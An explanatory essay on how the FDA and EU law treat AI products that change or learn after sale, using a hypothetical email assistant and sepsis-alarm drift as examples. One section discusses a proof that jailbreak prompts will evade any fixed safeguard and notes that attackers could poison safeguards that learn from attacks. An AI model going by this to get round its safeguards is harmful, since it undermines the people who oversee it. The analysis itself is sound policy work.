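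One afternoon she types, "Skip the courier's messages today, I'm talking to them." The assistant replies that it will hide them until midnight and offers a button to change this. She has an account with the courier, so the assistant also asks whether to make an exception to her rule. She agrees, and at midnight the code deletes the exception.

The assistant saves its other lessons for a weekly update. Before installing it, the makers' software checks that it still handles the messages that the version Ines knows got right, with extra weight on bills and deadlines. On Monday she receives a short notice:

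| Proposed change | What it would have done last month | Ines's choice |
|---|---|---|
| File the printing firm's invoices under Bills | Moved one message | Accept |
| Hide offers from office suppliers | Hidden 14 messages, two of which she answered | Reject |

She can accept a change for one sender only, and undo it later. If she undoes a change that hid messages, those messages come back as unread. The assistant records that she rejected the rule about office suppliers and won't propose anything similar without new evidence.

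Once the user has actually checked 30 of its filing decisions, the assistant files ordinary mail by itself. It still asks before hiding a new kind of message, but no more than twice a day, and if she doesn't answer, it leaves the message in her inbox. It also shows her one in 20 of the messages it would otherwise hide, so she can find mistakes she didn't suspect.

In February, the delivery company writes that it will close her account unless she confirms her address. The company is on her list, so the message stays in her inbox whatever the assistant has learned about delivery companies. A debt collector writing to her for the first time would not be on the list. If the assistant mistook that message for junk it already has permission to hide, she would have a one in 20 chance of seeing it.

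## How regulators treat products that change after sale

No regulator has to approve Ines's email assistant before she installs it. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients often needs approval, so regulators have had to decide what happens to that approval when the software changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers get future changes approved in advance. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation place duties on the makers of systems that learn, and its new Product Liability Directive makes them liable for some of the harm that learning causes.

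### Approving a change before making it

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A maker that wants to change its device significantly usually has to apply again. This works better for a hip implant than for a program that could improve every month. The FDA therefore proposed in 2019 that makers describe future changes in their original application. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

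The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether software will make the change automatically, whether the change will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients, and how often updates will happen.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
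- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a new version misses a pass mark because of the planned change, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. A maker that departs from its plan may need to submit a new application, and the FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop its sale. Under the guidance, makers should also test each new version against both the original device and the version before it. This helps prevent the slow decline that can occur when a maker compares each release only with the previous one.

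These plans can cover continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes, including ones that a device makes continuously as it receives new data, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. This is more permissive than the aviation guidance, which excludes learning in operation. But according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), devices on the market are generally locked after approval, and makers have to validate any later change.

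#### A change inside the plan and one outside it

In one hypothetical example, the FDA describes an intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The program's plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original model's.

The FDA leaves the numbers open. Suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable patients, the margin is three percentage points, and the retrained version detects 89% in a test on n unstable patients. Treating the 90% as exact, the maker can be 95% confident that the new sensitivity is at least about

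0.89 − 1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / n)

With 400 patients this is 86.4%, below the limit of 87%, so the maker cannot release the new version. With 1,000 patients it is 87.4%, so the maker can release the new version without asking the FDA again if false alarms have also fallen significantly.

Now suppose the maker discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Earlier warnings might save lives, but the plan doesn't mention them or include a method for testing them. The maker must submit a new application before it can sell the program for this purpose.

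A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker tests it differently. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. That change would need a new application.

#### How makers have used these plans

Plans are optional, and few makers have used them. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

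Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan can work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve by its maker, Imvaria. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old version if these are missing. Imvaria tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version detected 34 of these cases and the new one detected 37. The new version also correctly ruled out the disease slightly more often.

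The plan required evidence that sensitivity had not fallen by more than ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed, although three extra patients are too few to show that it is better. The margin was generous because the old version's sensitivity was only 41%, so a ten-point fall would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients it had detected. A separate rule required sensitivity above 30%.

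Imvaria trained the new version on the same group of patients as the old one, so the update was a planned release, not the result of learning from live use. Reusing the same 300 test patients for many future versions would let some versions pass by luck.

### Duties on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that may adapt after deployment, so it covers both frozen and adaptive systems. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Ines's assistant created such a loop when it hid invoices and then counted her failure to open them as agreement, although an email sorter would not normally be high-risk.

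High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the Act's requirements. They need a new one after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the maker defined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could therefore adjust its alarm threshold within a documented range without a new assessment, but it would need one if it began to diagnose heart failure.

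This resembles the FDA's approach, but the details are much less settled. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a maker must define the permitted changes. Medical device makers must also follow the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU still has no counterpart to the FDA's plans.

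The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were postponed by a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In general, the duties apply to high-risk systems already on sale before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to leave older products unchanged, or to argue that what a product learns isn't a change to its design.

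#### Machines with self-evolving safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, such as a sensor system that decides when a robot must stop. An independent body, not the maker, must assess these components. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people could disagree about whether the term covers components that stopped learning before sale.

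The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The assessment also sets limits on the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, if a robot arm stops when somebody comes within a metre, and the risk assessment found that a shorter distance would be dangerous, the robot may learn to stop at a greater distance but not at a shorter one, such as 80 centimetres.

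A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine has to record data on its safety decisions, and the maker keeps this data for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. These records would help investigators find out what a machine had learned before an accident.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amended AI Act, so the Act's duties may apply differently to machinery than to medical devices.

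### Who pays for what a product has learned

The Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under rules from 1985. The new Directive treats software as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

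Courts must consider a product's ability to learn when deciding whether it is defective. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final directive also includes the ability to acquire new features. According to its preamble, a maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

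Under the 1985 rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect had probably arisen after sale. Under the new rules, that defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within the maker's control. A maker has this control while it can still send updates, which may be for years if the product is connected. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification, including one caused by continuous learning, restarts the period.

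A maker can therefore make a planned change without a new conformity assessment and still be liable for the harm it causes. But the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so Ines could not use it to recover a late fee after her assistant hid a bill. It also excludes property and data that people use only for their work.

### NIST's case for constant updating

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance, has argued that approving a system's security once is not enough. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and used it to support continuous monitoring and updating. NIST's approach is to keep people looking for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, block those prompts with regular updates, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack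 succeeds.

The proof, which Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts from work by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Gregory Chaitin, concerns a checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so no program that short can print some of them.
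2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about one particular prompt.
3. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
4. The search program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
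5. A short program has now printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the fact.

The proof shows that no fixed checker can prove every true statement about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of safeguards, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt, and a filter doesn't need that length to block the prompt. For example, the theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt, which no attack could evade. Such a filter would be useless, and the conclusion may still be true of useful ones, but that needs a separate argument. The many successful attacks that Vassilev cites are better evidence for the need to monitor than the theorem is.

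The theorem still applies after an update, because each new set of safeguards is also finite. NIST has the more modest stated goal of making new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

In NIST's approach, people find weaknesses and strengthen the safeguards. The proof therefore does not show whether a system that updates itself becomes safer or more dangerous. Such a system needs monitoring even without attackers, because ordinary experience can change it. If its safeguards also learned automatically from attempted attacks, attackers could train the safeguards to block legitimate requests, much as SpamBayes learned from hostile messages to block real mail.

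### One device drifting at one hospital

Suppose 40 hospitals use a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. At first, it detects 80% of cases. At each hospital, it adjusts its alarm threshold according to which alarms the staff accept or dismiss. The nurses at one understaffed hospital dismiss many alarms without checking them. The program counts these as false alarms and becomes less sensitive, until it detects only 60% of cases there. If that hospital has 20 cases a month, the program now misses eight of them instead of four. Average sensitivity across all 40 hospitals falls only to 79.5%.

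#### Who would detect it

The nurses might welcome the quieter wards, and an alarm that fails to sound gives them nothing to report. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. They cite a review that examined 943 reports about 823 AI devices and found the database inadequate for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

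Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a monitoring system that compares new patients' data with earlier data. In a test on sepsis records, it raised no false alarms about patients from the same hospital. With groups of at least 500 patients, it detected every switch to a different hospital. But this part of AEGIS would miss the problem here, because it checks for changes in the patients and only the program has changed.

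The maker could instead run each hospital's current version on a fixed set of old cases. AEGIS does this too, and flagged one version for review after its sensitivity fell by 2.1 points. At the understaffed hospital, this check would reveal the fall from 80% to 60% without waiting for more patients to be harmed.

Someone also has to compare the program's alarms with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, because a change in the patients would not show up in old cases. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the program misses at least eight of a month's 20 sepsis cases. That would happen in about 3% of months if sensitivity is still 80%, and in about 58% of months if it has fallen to 60%. If the hospital instead investigated after at least 18 misses in 60 cases over three months, it would detect the fall about 95% of the time.

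#### Who must act and who pays

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The maker, through the monitoring in its plan, if it has one | The maker, through its surveillance after sale. From August 2028, the hospital must also monitor the program under the AI Act |
| Action | The maker must correct the fault, and the FDA can order a recall in serious cases | The maker must correct the fault. Under the AI Act, a hospital that suspects a risk must stop using the program and tell the maker and the authorities |
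| Payment | Depends on state law and how the FDA authorised the device | The maker, if the patient shows that a defect caused an injury |

If the maker's FDA plan had set a minimum sensitivity of 75% for every hospital, the program should have rejected the harmful update. The FDA also suggests that makers consider whether they need a rollback plan. Rolling back the program at this hospital would restore its sensitivity, but the nurses' dismissals would lower it again unless the maker also changed the update rule.

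A maker allowed to change its program under the FDA's plan may still have to compensate an injured patient. Patients can often sue under state law over a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an existing one. Federal law blocks many such claims if the device went through the FDA's stricter approval process for high-risk products.

In the EU, the maker might argue that the nurses taught the program to ignore sepsis. This argument is unlikely to protect the maker, because it designed the program to learn from the nurses and could still send updates. Under the Directive, the maker owes the patient the same amount even if the hospital contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

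The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. The most useful evidence would be the program's learned state on the day it missed the patient.

### Too strict, or not strict enough

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that regulation could delay useful improvements unless makers have well-designed change plans. For example, if local learning could raise the sepsis program's sensitivity from 80% to 85%, a hospital with 20 cases a month would catch one more patient each month. Waiting nine months for approval would mean missing nine patients at that hospital alone.

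The low use of change plans is weak evidence that the rules block learning, because some makers may have had no significant changes in mind, and Dabek and colleagues could not identify what held the others back. A greater obstacle for adaptive agents is that the FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker can list such changes for an alarm threshold, but not for a general assistant that writes its own rules.

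The opposite objection is that these rules let through versions no regulator has examined. The FDA approves a maker's method for testing a change and relies on the maker to apply it to each new version. If the sepsis program updated itself monthly at all 40 hospitals, it would produce 480 versions a year. Some unsafe versions could pass by luck, as with nightly updates to an email assistant, unless the tests became stricter, which would require more cases from each hospital. The plans are also hard to judge from public records. Dabek and colleagues found that only 72% of the plans they examined reported all four elements they looked for, though the missing elements may be in documents the FDA has not published.

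Lawmakers disagree over whether the FDA needs new powers. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs more authority to monitor AI devices in use, and that some of those involved think its existing powers are enough.

Liability gives makers a reason to test even when no regulator reviews the results. It could also discourage them from selling products that learn. But in the EU, stopping a product from learning does not end its maker's responsibility for it. If the sepsis program stopped learning and the hospital's patients changed, the maker could be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.
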